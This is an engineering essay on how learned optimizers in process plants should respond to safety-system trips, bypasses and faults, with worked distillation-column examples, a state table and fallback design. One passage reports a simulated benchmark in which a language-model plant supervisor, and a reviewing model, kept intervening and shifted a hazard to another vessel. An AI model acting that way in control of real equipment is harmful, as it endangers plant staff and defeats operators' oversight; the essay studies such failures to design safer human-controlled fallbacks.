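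*Experimental Validation of Fully Distributed Peer-to-Peer Optimal Voltage Control* (2019) reports the same behaviour in a controller that used explicit optimization equations and was not learned. Several inverters (devices that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid) cooperated to keep voltages within limits. The researchers created an overvoltage that the inverters could not correct even at full output. When they removed the cause after about 4 minutes, the inverters stayed at their limit for several minutes more. No single inverter had enough information to determine that the problem had no solution, and the column optimizer also lacks this information after a trip. A related problem occurs during reinforcement learning training. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes the average action drifting so far towards its limit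 that the agent effectively stops exploring.

Once a loop has fully wound up, the length of the shutdown matters less, but an unprotected loop can overshoot by a large amount after a long shutdown. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, simulated a heating loop that stayed active while the plant was off from 22:00 to 06:00. After the restart, the valve stayed fully open and the room overshot its setpoint by more than 6 °C and had not recovered when the simulation ended. With the controller off during the night, the overshoot was under 0.5 °C. A room heats slowly and has no trip point that it could reach within minutes, so the column would run into problems sooner.

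Repeated overshoots place repeated demands on the safety system. A column on instrumentation.co.za describes an explosives plant where a cheap controller without wind-up protection produced potentially serious temperature overshoots. The high-temperature trip worked each time. A safety function with a PFD of 0.01 has an almost 10% chance of failing at least once in ten such overshoots.

On a trend display, the column's wind-up appears as a staircase in the steam setpoint, which rises 0.3 t/h every 5 minutes while the steam flow stays at zero. The valve signal is less informative. According to the teaching site Controlguru, wind-up is hard to diagnose by eye because a displayed output can sit flat at its limit while the algorithm keeps integrating. An engineer should therefore plot the setpoint and flow together, since a gap that widens at regular intervals is easy to recognize.

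The underlying fault is that nothing compares the command with what reaches the equipment. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) presents a simulated reactor and distillation plant for testing language models as plant supervisors. The simulator keeps four values for each valve or flow: the control system's request, the request after any supervisory change, the command after safety overrides, and what the equipment delivers. A grid controller in *A Data-driven Nonlinear Recharge Controller for Energy Storage in Frequency Regulation* (2021) uses the gap between commanded and actual output to limit its wind-up. The column's optimizer could similarly track the actual steam flow.

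### Feed moved between units

Many optimizers control more than one unit. Suppose a second, identical column runs beside the first, and the optimizer also splits 120 t/h of feed equally between them. If the first column trips, the effect depends on what the objective rewards.

If the objective rewards low steam use per tonne of feed, the stopped column scores very well because it takes in feed and uses no steam, so the optimizer sends it more. Normally half of the 60 t/h feed leaves the top as vapour, but without steam all of it runs down to the bottom. If the bottom pump can remove 40 t/h and the column has room for 10 tonnes, the liquid fills that room in 30 minutes. If the optimizer adds 5 t/h of feed at each cycle, the room fills in about 21 minutes. The trend shows feed and bottom level rising while steam is zero. Operators usually cut the feed by hand soon after a trip, which prevents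 the overfill unless the optimizer raises the feed again.

If the objective rewards product, the optimizer moves feed to the column that is still running. That column's pressure stays at its setpoint until its cooling valve is fully open. If each further 5 t/h then adds 0.2 bar, four moves raise the pressure from 9.2 bar to the trip point of 10.0 bar in 20 minutes, and the second column trips too. On the trends, the running column's pressure rises slightly after each write, at 5-minute intervals, with no disturbance in that column to explain the rise.

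In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, harm moved from one vessel to another. A vent on the reactor slowly lost capacity, and a language-model agent responded by repeatedly cutting throughput and changing the pressure setpoint. Without an agent, the plant would have stopped at about 178 minutes because of a high level at the bottom of the column. With the agent, it stopped at about 237 minutes because a drum at the top ran low, after the simulated vent fault had ended. A second version, in which another call to the language model reviewed each action, failed in the same way at about 246 minutes. These are single simulated runs. The benchmark also ends a run when any of six major safety functions acts, so it cannot show how a supervisor behaves after the plant stops.

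### Dead measurements and inferred qualities

The column's purity analyser samples the bottom product line. If operators stop the bottom pump, the liquid in the sample line stops moving and the analyser keeps measuring the same liquid. If the reading is stuck below the target, the optimizer raises the steam setpoint to 26 t/h as before. If it is stuck above the target, the optimizer lowers the setpoint by 0.3 t/h each cycle to save steam, reaching 14 t/h after 100 minutes, close to the 12 t/h that the procedure specifies. The same missing signal can therefore cause a second demand after one trip and no trouble after the next, so a single uneventful restart is weak evidence that the connection is sound.

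A frozen purity reading loses its normal scatter on the trend, as the safety transmitter's reading does behind a closed hand valve. A reading that drops to zero is easier to see but can affect the process faster. If the optimizer sizes its moves by the error and has no limit on each move, it could raise steam from 20 to 26 t/h in a single write.

Where no analyser exists, software commonly estimates purity from temperatures and pressures. Engineers call the result an inferred quality, or soft sensor. Suppose the estimate for the column's top product is

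purity (%) = 99 − 0.1 × (top temperature in °C − 80).

At the normal 80 °C, the estimated purity is 99%. When the column has cooled to 40 °C, the estimate is 103%, which is impossible. An optimizer using this number would cut steam because the purity appears higher than necessary. The error develops over an hour or two as the column cools, and the trend shows a smooth curve that follows the temperature. Software that limits the estimate to 100% hides the most obvious symptom, but the optimizer still receives a wrong value.

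Such estimates can also stay wrong after the restart, because many plants correct them with laboratory results. If a sample from the stopped column measures 97% while the estimate is 103%, the software may subtract 6 points from later estimates. After the restart, a true purity of 99% would appear as 93%, and the optimizer would add steam until the next laboratory result, perhaps 8 hours later, even if the trip lasted only an hour. A step in the correction term at the time of the sample is a sign of this error.

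### Restart moves that the optimizer undoes

Suppose the operator notices the 26 t/h setpoint before resetting the trip and enters 12 t/h, as the procedure requires. An optimizer that writes complete setpoints will replace the 12 with 26 at its next cycle, at most 5 minutes later. One that adds its move to the present setpoint will write 12.3, then 12.6, and reach 15.6 t/h after an hour, when the procedure may still call for 12. Complete setpoints cause harm faster, but the increments are harder to notice because each looks like a minor adjustment.

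When the optimizer completely rewrites the setpoint, the trend has a distinctive pattern in which the setpoint steps down at an arbitrary minute, when the operator enters it, and jumps back at a multiple of 5 minutes. An operator who sees this will probably switch the optimizer off, which ends the event. The risk is higher when one person in the control room enters a setpoint of 12 and looks away while another in the field waits for the column to heat slowly.

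Putting the steam controller in manual also stops the effect, because a controller in manual ignores its setpoint. But in some control systems the optimizer can still write to the setpoint while the controller is in manual. When the operator returns the controller to automatic an hour later, it immediately starts moving the valve to reach 26 t/h. A DCS that makes the setpoint follow the measured flow in manual avoids this, at least for the setpoint the loop uses when it returns to automatic.

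### A forced transmitter during maintenance

An optimizer that uses a false value can do more harm during maintenance than during a trip, because the equipment is running, sometimes with its protection disabled. While a technician holds the column's safety transmitter at a forced 9.0 bar, an optimizer that relies on it calculates the same 1.0 bar of margin at every cycle and raises the pressure setpoint by 0.1 bar each time. The pressure loop uses its own transmitter, so it follows the setpoint. The column's pressure rises from 9.2 to 10.0 bar in eight moves, or 40 minutes.

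No trip follows because the safety function also receives the forced 9.0 bar, which leaves only the relief valve to limit the pressure. A fixed upper limit on the pressure setpoint, say 9.5 bar, would stop the climb after three moves, so this failure requires both a missing force signal and a missing or badly chosen limit. On the trend, one pressure transmitter stays flat at exactly 9.0 bar while the other climbs in steps.

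Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a related fault, in which the control system's reading of reactor pressure was 1.2 bar too low. A loop that held this reading at its normal 3.0 bar would push the real pressure towards 4.2 bar, past the 4.0 bar at which a safety function stops the heating. In the run without an agent, a high liquid level in the column's reboiler, not reactor pressure, stopped the plant at 197.5 minutes, about 3 hours after the fault began. The safety functions used the true pressure, so the reactor kept its protection throughout, whereas the column with a forced safety transmitter would not. In a separate test, statistical monitoring flagged the same bias within a minute because the reading no longer agreed with other measurements, while a larger disturbance to the process appeared only about half an hour after the fault. Comparing transmitters can therefore give warning well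 before the process moves far.

### When nothing bad follows

After many trips, an optimizer that receives no trip signal can do no harm. The clearest case is a full unit shutdown in which operators put every loop the optimizer writes to in manual, close the valves and isolate the unit. The optimizer can keep writing setpoints, but nothing in the plant follows them. Predictive controllers also commonly stop writing to a loop when it leaves the mode that accepts outside setpoints, as it does when operators put it in manual.

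An optimizer that keeps acting on a shut-down unit is harmless only if the restart begins from known values. Someone has to enter the procedure's setpoints before the loops return to automatic, and the optimizer has to stay off until the column is running normally. The stopped unit also must not share feed, steam or cooling with running units that the optimizer controls, or the neighbouring column can still trip.

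Short trips are mostly harmless to the optimizer's setpoints. During a 4-minute spurious trip it makes at most one move, and 0.3 t/h of extra steam makes no practical difference, but the flow controller can still wind up fully in that time. An optimizer that only advises operators is also safer, because a person would have to accept 20 pointless increases in steam to a column with no flow.

Partial trips are the worst case. When a safety function closes one valve but leaves the feed, pumps and other loops running, live measurements still respond a little to the optimizer's moves, and operators are too busy to watch its setpoints.

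### MISO's state estimator in August 2003

A documented case comes from the blackout that spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Canada on 14 August 2003. MISO, which monitored grid reliability for much of the Midwest, used a state estimator, a program that calculates the grid's voltages and power flows from measurements and a model of the network. The model must specify which transmission lines are in service. A second program used the state estimator's results to test which single failures would overload other lines.

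According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the estimator's results at about 12:15 disagreed badly with the measurements. One line, Bloomington–Denois Creek, was out of service, but the estimator did not yet receive its status automatically. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every 5 minutes so he could work on the problem, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

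At 14:02 contact with a tree tripped another line, Stuart–Atlanta, in a neighbouring organization's area. MISO's estimator had no automatic link to that line's status either. Staff restarted the automatic runs at about 14:40, and the estimator failed again because its model still showed the line in service. When an engineer identified the line as the likely cause at 15:09, a MISO operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer kept trying until about 15:29, when the operator called the neighbouring organization and learned that the line had tripped. Both programs were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about 2 minutes before the uncontrolled cascade began.

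While the estimator was out, MISO could not tell that losing one more major line in northern Ohio would overload others. The Task Force sorts the causes into four groups and lists the missing Stuart–Atlanta data in the last. The first three are the local utility FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network, its operators' lack of information after their alarm system failed, and its failure to trim trees. The Task Force also found that losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system. A working estimator would have given MISO a chance to warn FirstEnergy, but it is unknown whether FirstEnergy would have acted in time.

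The MISO case differs from the column in two ways. The estimator wrote nothing to the grid, so the wrong line status led only to lost warnings. It also failed visibly, because it checked its modeled flows against measured ones and they disagreed. A learned optimizer may have no such check and can return an ordinary-looking setpoint from a wrong equipment status. On the column, a setpoint of 26 t/h with a measured flow of zero is the same kind of disagreement, and the DCS already has both numbers needed to detect it. Even with a clear sign of trouble, MISO's staff took about 50 minutes, from 14:40 to 15:29, to find the one line whose status was wrong.

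## What the optimizer should do in each safety state

After a trip on the column, the DCS can compare the steam setpoint with the measured flow within seconds, so engineers can program the first response there as state logic. These fixed, testable rules determine what the optimizer may do for each safety status. Engineers have to choose each response in advance, because operators dealing with a trip have no time to work out which setpoints still matter.

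### Five responses and how to choose among them

The DCS can respond to a change in safety status in five ways:

- continue: the optimizer writes setpoints as usual
- freeze: the optimizer stops writing, and its last setpoints stay in place
- drop: the optimizer loses the affected setpoints or measurements and keeps the rest
- fall back: the DCS replaces the optimizer's setpoints with prepared ones, or changes the mode of the loop
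- narrow: the optimizer keeps writing, but within tighter limits

In most cases, the right response depends on whether the setpoint still has the effect that the optimizer's model predicts and whether the column is less protected than the hazard study assumed. After a trip, the steam setpoint has no effect, so the DCS should remove it from the optimizer's control. During a bypass, every setpoint still works but the column is less protected, so the DCS should keep the pressure further from 10.0 bar.

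The design then takes six steps:

1. List every safety function that acts on equipment the optimizer influences, including neighbouring units that share feed, steam or cooling.
2. For each function, write down which setpoints lose their effect in a trip and which measurements stop describing the process. A steam trip on the column disables the steam setpoint and, before long, makes the purity reading useless.
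3. Define each state by its signals, and add a check that does not depend on the link to the SIS, such as steam flow against its setpoint.
4. Choose one of the five responses for each setpoint in each state.
5. Write down the fallback values and limits, with the reason for each number.
6. Decide what happens when two states apply at once. The simplest rule is to use the more restrictive response for each setpoint.

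### How a lower loop reports that it cannot follow

Control engineers have long had a smaller version of this problem in cascades, where one controller writes the setpoint of another. Their solution is a value that travels upward. In Foundation Fieldbus, a standard for digital communication between transmitters, valves and controllers, each controller sends the one above it a back-calculated value and a status. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manufacturer's manual, gives the purpose as preventing wind-up and allowing a smooth return to closed-loop control. RegLab's *Соответствие состояния данных переменных*, a reference page on a Russian website, lists what the status can mean:

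- limited: the lower controller cannot use a higher value (or a lower one)
- constant: the value cannot move in either direction, whatever the process does
- initialization request: the lower loop is broken or in the wrong mode, and the value is a starting point for the controller above
- not invited: the lower controller has no target mode that would use this input

A supervisory computer can read the same information. In RemoteCascade mode, a host computer writes a controller's setpoint, and the controller returns its status and the setpoint it is actually using after limits and ramps. On the column, the steam controller reached its output limit at 14:01, and the optimizer made its first wrong move at 14:05. If the optimizer had obeyed the "limited high" status at 14:05, it would have made none of its 20 moves. But the setpoint would still have been 20 t/h at the restart instead of the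 12 t/h the procedure calls for, and the status would not have shown why the loop was at its limit. A bypass leaves this status unchanged because the loop still works.

The engineer has to connect the upward signal. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* explains that an engineer can skip the initialization by leaving the input unwired and manually setting its status to "good". The upper controller would then receive a "good" status throughout a trip.

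Tracking goes further by making the controller follow the real state of the equipment. Rosemount's controller has an on/off input that starts external tracking. When that input is on and the designer has enabled the option, the controller enters a mode called Local Override, and its output takes a value the designer supplies. On the column, the engineer would connect "steam trip active" to this input and supply 0%, so the control valve would close behind the shut-off valve instead of opening fully. A second option makes the setpoint follow the measured flow in this mode, so the setpoint falls to zero with the flow. When the controller returns to automatic, the setpoint keeps its last value, 0 t/h instead of 26.

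The controller's target mode can undo all this. This is the mode the controller should go to, and it is stored separately from the actual mode. During the trip the actual mode is Local Override, but the target may still be RemoteCascade. When the operator resets the trip and the tracking input switches off, the controller can go straight back to the optimizer's setpoint. State logic should therefore change the target to automatic as soon as the trip begins, and change it back only at re-entry.

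The optimizer also needs tracking, so that it adds each move to the measured flow instead of its own previous output. It then calculates 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 t/h at every cycle, and the moves do not accumulate. The move is still wrong, but small. Tracking does not work for a learned policy that calculates a complete setpoint from the latest measurements, because there is no previous output to replace. Only a limit in the DCS can contain that policy's setpoint.

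A bad measurement can also stop a loop from following the optimizer. Rockwell Automation's *Processing Faults* describes a controller that goes to manual when its measurement is bad or its output has a fault, unless it is already in an override or hand mode. If the column's steam flow meter fails, such a controller stops following the steam setpoint, and the optimizer must receive the mode change or it will keep writing setpoints that have no effect. Most of these functions are old, and Honeywell's *Advanced Process Manager Control Functions and Algorithms* (2003) has headings for safety shutdown, external mode switching, initialization, wind-up protection and a watchdog timer. An engineer can therefore often build much of the state logic from functions the DCS already has.

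### Watchdog timers and shedding

A watchdog timer covers a failure of the optimizer itself, which the status signals described so far do not. The timer restarts whenever an expected message arrives, and acts if none arrives in time. A fieldbus controller in RemoteCascade mode has one. According to the troubleshooting table on ManualsOnline, the controller switches to automatic if the host does not write a setpoint with a good status within a set time, which engineers call shedding. The same controller sheds to manual if the host was writing the valve position directly.

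State logic can make the controller shed without any special programming by having the DCS mark the optimizer's setpoint status as bad when a trip begins.

If the shed time is 60 seconds and the optimizer writes every 5 minutes, the controller will shed after every write. The table suggests increasing the shed time. If an engineer instead has the communication software repeat the last setpoint every few seconds, the shed timer will never run out, even if the optimizer has crashed. It is safer to have the optimizer's calculation add 1 to a counter each time it finishes, and to have the DCS take the optimizer off if the counter has not changed for 11 minutes, which allows one missed cycle. No timer can detect an optimizer that runs on schedule but calculates the wrong setpoint.

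### How predictive controllers drop variables

Predictive controllers offer the closest precedent for an optimizer that loses part of its plant. Qin and Badgwell, in a 2003 survey of commercial products, list five general objectives in order of importance, and the last is to control as much of the plant as possible when signals and valves fail. At each execution the controller reads its measurements along with the status of every sensor and every loop beneath it, then works out which variables it can still use:

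| Condition | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Lower loop at its limit | Adds a temporary limit, so that the setpoint can move only in the other direction |
| Lower loop disabled | Stops using the setpoint, and treats it as a measured disturbance |
| Analyser result late | Skips the correction for a number of executions, then stops controlling that variable |
| Non-critical measurement failed | Two leading products substitute the model's prediction; one of them drops the variable after a set time |
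| Critical measurement failed | Both products turn off at once |

The engineer decides which measurements are critical. Column pressure clearly is, because without it the optimizer cannot determine how close the column is to its trip point. Purity can be non-critical for an hour or so, because it changes slowly and the model can estimate it in place of the analyser.

These rules have two gaps. First, most of the products detected only complete sensor failures, in which the reading goes outside preset limits. They would miss a safety transmitter forced to 9.0 bar or an analyser that keeps measuring the same trapped liquid, so state logic has to mark those readings bad from other evidence, such as the force signal or a stopped bottom pump. Second, the model's range is limited. After a steam trip, a predictive controller would treat steam as a disturbance that has fallen from 20 t/h to zero,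 and most models come from data at steam flows far from zero.

Qin and Badgwell report that one vendor had already dealt with this for a neural network. Its product calculates a confidence index while it runs and, when the inputs leave the region of the training data, gradually turns the network off and relies on a simpler linear model. This is sensible when a plant drifts into new operating conditions, but much less useful in a trip, because the linear model is wrong there too.

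The vendor data date from about 1999, and today's products may detect more. Two kinds of learned optimizer still differ in how well they can recalculate the controllable part of the plant at every step. One kind uses a learned model to search for the best moves at each cycle, so an engineer can remove the steam setpoint from the search. The other is a learned policy that turns measurements directly into setpoints. If the DCS blocks its steam move, the policy still outputs a pressure setpoint that suits the blocked move. Ten setpoints give 1,023 possible non-empty sets of available setpoints, and nobody will train a policy properly on all of them.

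### Why the last setpoint can be a poor fallback

When a controller sheds to automatic, the setpoint normally stays where it was. Many plants use this fallback by default, often because no one chose another. It works for a few minutes, but over several hours it can cause a demand on the safety system, because the optimizer's last setpoint suits the conditions when it stopped.

Suppose the optimizer fails at 3 a.m. with the column at 9.2 bar and 20 t/h of steam. The vapour condenses at 60 °C and the cooling water is at 18 °C, so the difference is 42 °C. The condenser is near its capacity. By 3 p.m. the water has warmed steadily to 26 °C. At 9.2 bar the difference would then be 34 °C, and the condenser could remove only about 81% as much heat, enough for roughly 16 t/h of steam. A working optimizer would have cut the steam as the cooling valve approached its limit. With the setpoint frozen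 at 20 t/h, the pressure rises until the vapour is hot enough to restore the 42 °C difference. If each degree takes 0.2 bar, the pressure reaches 10.0 bar when the water is at 22 °C, at about 9 a.m. This places a demand on the safety function although no plant equipment has failed.

The last setpoint may also be a result of the fault. In the earlier example, a column that sheds at 15:40 holds 26 t/h. An optimizer that moves several setpoints can stop partway through a change, after raising the feed but before raising the steam.

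A prepared fallback avoids these problems if the engineer chooses it for the worst normal weather. At 9.0 bar the column's vapour condenses at about 59 °C, so with the water at 26 °C the condenser can handle just under 16 t/h. A fallback of 9.0 bar and 15 t/h is therefore safe in all normal weather. It reduces production, because operators have to cut the feed by about a quarter to keep the product pure. The change also disturbs the column, so the DCS should make it gradually, at perhaps 0.5 t/h a minute, and only after a short freeze. The cooling water warms by about 0.1 °C in an 11-minute freeze, which makes no difference.

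### Whether a learned optimizer should receive the status

Engineers disagree about how much a learned optimizer should take part in these decisions. Some think it should receive trip and bypass signals as inputs and adapt to them, as a predictive controller does. *Data based fault tolerant model predictive control* gives this view some support. It tested a predictive controller on a simulated refinery-type process that removes aromatic compounds. The controller detects faults in sensors and valves, then corrects the signals or reconfigures itself. It coped with the most common faults and made less off-specification product. A unit with many setpoints has the most to gain, because the optimizer can keep earning money from the part that still runs.

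The other view is that state logic should remove the optimizer's authority without giving it any say. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) uses a structure that suits this view. Its learned controller supervises a simulated 320 MW nuclear reactor through conventional loops, which stay in place so that others can override the controller and impose physical limits. The controller's listed inputs are the plant's state, the limits on that state and the power demand, with no trip or bypass signal. The study was not designed to test safety status, so it is a precedent only for the architecture.

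Trips are rare in training data. Three years of 5-minute data contain about 315,000 rows, and one 2-hour trip a year supplies 72 of them, or 0.02%. Modelling teams often delete shutdowns before training, which leaves the trip input at 0 in every row. Ordinary neural-network training corrects each weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on the trip input stays at its random starting value. When a real trip first changes the input to 1, that weight shifts the steam setpoint up or down by an arbitrary amount. Some data-preparation software deletes data columns that never change, in which case the signal never reaches the model. Simulated trips can supply the missing examples, to the extent that the simulator accurately models a process column without steam.

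State logic responds to its first real trip exactly as it did in testing, and an engineer can check the rule in an afternoon by switching the bit on. Its weakness is any state the designers didn't list, such as two functions tripping together in an unexpected order. A learned optimizer might handle such a state well, but there would be no way to know beforehand.

Suppose the trip bit switches on falsely while the column is running normally beside its twin, with 60 t/h of feed going to each. An optimizer that has learned to send feed away from a stopped column will move it to the twin. As in the earlier case, four moves of 5 t/h are enough to trip the twin, so the false bit causes a real demand on the safety system. If state logic removes the optimizer's authority instead, the plant loses a few hours of optimization.

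State logic can also cause harm if it acts on a false trip bit alone, because the tracking arrangement described above would close the steam control valve on a healthy column. The DCS should therefore require a second sign, either the shut-off valve's position switch or a steam flow near zero, before it moves the valve. If the bit is set but steam is still flowing, either the bit is false or the shut-off valve failed to close when the SIS commanded it. The control system's own pressure transmitter helps to distinguish the two cases. At 9.2 bar the bit is probably false, and the DCS only needs to take the optimizer off and raise an alarm. At 9.9 bar the DCS should cut the steam with the control valve at once. Cutting the steam this way would be a useful extra defence, but the hazard study should not credit it as a safety function.

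The opposite error, a bit that stays off during a real trip, makes both designs fail if they rely on the bit. To catch this error, the DCS should take the optimizer off if the measured steam flow stays below half its setpoint for 2 minutes, regardless of the SIS status.

The second position is the better basis, because its failures have minor consequences and an engineer can test its rules. It is compatible with the first, since an optimizer can receive the status and adapt within whatever authority the state logic leaves it, for example on the running column. Sun and colleagues' method includes the limits themselves among its inputs, which suggests a simple way to do this. When a bypass begins, the state logic could lower the pressure limit from 9.5 to 9.0 bar and pass the new number to the optimizer, which has been trained on many different limits even if never on a bypass. The DCS must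 still enforce the limit, because the method aims only to stay within every limit for a whole run with a high probability of at least 1 − *K*δ, where *K* is the number of limits and δ the allowance for each. With two limits and a δ of 0.05, that permits violations in up to one run in ten.

No published work appears to test either design against a rare trip or a false status on a real plant, so this preference is based on reasoning about failure modes.

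### What the December 2025 guidance asks of owners

The joint guidance by CISA and its partner agencies is closer to the second position. It recommends that owners have a way back to conventional automation or manual control and set thresholds for using it, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Owners should also add AI failure states, including how to bypass or replace the AI system, to their functional safety and incident response procedures. Here "bypass" means taking the AI out, not disabling a safety function. The guidance also recommends new procedures for safe use that cover the AI's integration into the plant.

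CISA advises caution with software that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it wants owners to limit active control without a person in the loop. This is hard to apply to an optimizer that runs every 5 minutes, because an operator who approved every move would approve 288 a day for each setpoint and would soon stop checking them. A more practical reading is that a person should decide at changes of safety state, where decisions are rare and important. CISA suggests something similar for AI that updates control logic, listing safety thresholds, alternative sensors or state changes as possible points for human intervention.

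The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This matters for the choice of fallback because operators of a column that an optimizer has run for two years may rarely have set its steam by hand. A procedure that ends with "operator takes manual control" would then depend on a skill they have been losing.

The guidance is voluntary. When the AI is working as designed but the plant has tripped, the guidance sets no fallback values, does not distinguish holding the last setpoint from moving to a safe one, and gives no steps for returning the AI to service. An owner can follow all of it and the column can still restart at 26 t/h.

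### Giving control back to the optimizer

Resetting the trip and returning the optimizer to service should be separate decisions. The reset lets steam into a cold column, a condition the optimizer's model does not cover. The optimizer should return to service after the column has reached normal operation, often several hours later.

The control-room operator should request re-entry, and the DCS should refuse until its own checks pass. On the column it would check that:

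- the trip bit is off, the shut-off valve is open and the heartbeat is counting
- no bypass, force or manual work flag remains
- both loops are in automatic and close to their setpoints, with neither valve at its limit
- the purity reading shows its usual scatter, and any inferred quality agrees with a fresh laboratory sample
- the column has run steadily for 2 hours

The last condition keeps shutdown data out of the recent history that a model such as Imubit's uses to make predictions. After a bypass, the person who did the work should confirm that the safety function is back, because a jumper may still be in place even when there is no bypass signal. After an unexplained trip, or a second trip within a day, the decision should move from the operator to an engineer, who can look at what the optimizer was doing before the trip.

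The optimizer should then start from the actual values. In the fieldbus version, the steam controller sends its present setpoint to the host with an initialization request, and it accepts remote setpoints only after the host returns the same value with an acknowledgement. The first write therefore changes nothing. The designer can choose to send either the measured flow or the working setpoint. The two agree in steady operation, but if a loop has lost its steam they can differ by 20 t/h or more, and the measured flow is the safer choice.

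Ramp limits then control how fast the setpoint can change. Rosemount's controller has separate rates for raising and lowering a setpoint, which suits steam because a fast cut is usually safe and a fast increase may not be. A rate of zero turns ramping off, so an engineer who enters 0 to hold the setpoint still will get an immediate jump. The manual describes these rates for setpoints that an operator enters in automatic, so it is worth checking that they also apply to setpoints from a host. For the column, the DCS could limit increases to 0.1 t/h per cycle for the first hour (1.2 t/h in total) and to the normal 0.3 t/h per cycle after that.

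### The column's state table

The bypass state needs the most thought because the column runs normally but without its protection. The optimizer should be allowed to lower the steam but not raise it, a one-direction rule borrowed from predictive control, while the DCS holds the pressure at 9.0 bar. Freezing the steam would recreate the warm-afternoon problem with no trip to end it, and the full fallback would disturb a steady column while it is unprotected. If a cooling failure raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, the column takes 10 minutes to reach 10.0 bar, compared with 5 minutes from the optimizer's normal upper limit of 9.5 bar. The lower pressure reduces the condenser's capacity by about 2%, so the steam limit must first come down to about 19 t/h. These steps supplement the compensating measures that IEC requires.

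The optimizer should respond the same way to a maintenance override on the column's only safety transmitter, and it must also stop using that transmitter's reading. Because the maintenance has an expected duration, the DCS can start a timer and move to the full fallback if the job overruns.

Suppose the owner fits the three transmitters that degraded voting requires, and each has a 0.01 chance of being in a failed state when a demand comes. Ignoring common causes, two-out-of-three voting then fails with a probability of about 0.0003. If one transmitter drops out and the SIS requires both of the others to agree, the probability rises to about 0.02, roughly 67 times higher, and narrower limits are justified. If either of the remaining two can trip the column, the probability is about 0.0001, lower than before. The added risk in that case is a spurious trip from a faulty transmitter, which running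 at a lower pressure does little to prevent, so the optimizer can continue. The DCS needs a signal showing which of these two voting rules the SIS is using.

When the status is unknown, there could be a trip or a bypass, and the flow comparison would reveal only the trip. After a short freeze, the DCS should therefore apply the bypass limits if steam is flowing and disable the optimizer if it is not. The final row covers a failure of the optimizer.

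| State | How the DCS recognizes it | Steam setpoint | Pressure setpoint | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | SIS data fresh, no trip or bypass, steam flow close to its setpoint | Continue: optimizer, 14 to 26 t/h | Continue: optimizer, up to 9.5 bar | Any condition below |
| Trip active | Trip bit on, and shut-off valve closed or steam flow near zero | Fall back: optimizer off, control valve closed, setpoint follows flow | Fall back: optimizer off, cooling valve at the restart procedure's opening | Operator's reset, which begins start-up |
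| Part of the unit tripped (the second column) | Second column's trip bit on, and its steam flow near zero | Drop the second column's setpoints; continue on the first | Narrow: first column up to 9.2 bar, with its feed no higher than 60 t/h | Second column completes re-entry |
| Function bypassed | Bypass bit or manual work flag on | Narrow: optimizer may lower it, never above 19 t/h | Fall back: fixed at 9.0 bar | Signal clears and the person who did the work confirms |
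| Maintenance override | Override or force signal on the safety transmitter | As for a bypass; drop the transmitter's reading | As for a bypass; full fallback if the work overruns | As for a bypass |
| Degraded voting (with three transmitters) | Voting status from the SIS | Continue | Narrow to 9.2 bar if both remaining transmitters must agree; otherwise continue | SIS reports normal voting after the repair |
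| Start-up | Reset done, re-entry not yet complete | Fall back: 12 t/h, then the procedure's steps | Fall back: the procedure's values | Operator's request, after the DCS checks pass |
| Status unknown | Heartbeat stopped for 10 seconds, or SIS status and steam flow disagree | Freeze for 10 minutes, then as for a bypass; optimizer off at once if flow is near zero | Same as steam | Heartbeat and flow check good for 10 minutes; full re-entry if the optimizer was off |
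| Optimizer stopped | Its counter unchanged for 11 minutes | Fall back: 15 t/h, at 0.5 t/h a minute | Fall back: 9.0 bar | Full re-entry |

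## How close to a trip point the optimizer may run

The state table lets the optimizer raise the column's pressure to 9.5 bar during normal operation, 0.5 bar below the trip point. Another 0.05 bar would let the column take slightly more feed, but ordinary pressure variation would then cause about ten times as many demands. Before the optimizer goes into service, an engineer can estimate the increase in demands from a few weeks of pressure data and a list of past disturbances.

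### Why the optimizer moves to the limit

The column is more profitable at higher pressure, so the best pressure is always the highest one the optimizer may use. Adding setpoints doesn't change this much. If the objective and the limits are all linear functions of the setpoints, the best operating point lies at a corner where several limits meet. The column would typically run at its highest permitted pressure and its lowest acceptable purity. A learned policy reaches the same point by trial and error, because higher pressures bring more reward in training unless the objective includes a penalty for trips.

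With the cooling water at 18 °C, each extra 0.1 bar lets the condenser remove about 1.2% more heat, so the column can take about 1.2% more feed. Going from 9.2 to 9.5 bar adds roughly 3.6%, or 2.1 t/h on a feed of 60 t/h. Over 8,000 hours, that is about 17,000 tonnes more feed with no new equipment.

The 4% throughput gain that Linares and Spinner reported is similar in size, but it is a supplier's figure for the whole application, so we don't know how much of it came from running nearer to a limit. Still, where a pressure limit is the bottleneck, an operator who habitually stays well below it loses production.

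### Demands from ordinary variation

Small changes in feed, steam and cooling water keep moving the column's pressure around its setpoint, and occasionally several of them push it the same way. Rice's formula, from the 1940s, gives the number of times a year that a variable with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution rises through a given level:

rate = n × exp(−(L − m)² / (2s²))

- L is the level, here the trip point of 10.0 bar.
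- m is the mean pressure, which the optimizer's setpoint determines.
- s is the standard deviation of the pressure, 0.1 bar.
- n is the number of times a year that the pressure rises through its own mean.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The pressure rises through a level in the next moment only if it is just below that level and increasing. The number of crossings therefore depends on how much time the pressure spends near the level and how fast it moves there. For a steady Gaussian variable, the typical speed is the same at every level, so only the time differs between levels. That time is proportional to the height of the bell curve, which is lower at L than at its peak by the factor exp(−(L − m)² / (2s²)). Multiplying n by that factor gives the rate at L.

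An engineer can count n from a trend. If the column's pressure rises through its mean twice an hour on average, n is 2 × 8,760 = 17,520 a year. At 9.5 bar the margin is five standard deviations, the exponent is −12.5, and the rate is about 0.07 demands a year, or one in 15 years. The rate rises to 0.7 a year at 9.55 bar and 5.9 a year at 9.6 bar. Running at 9.6 bar instead of 9.5 bar therefore allows 1.2% more feed but causes 90 times as many demands.

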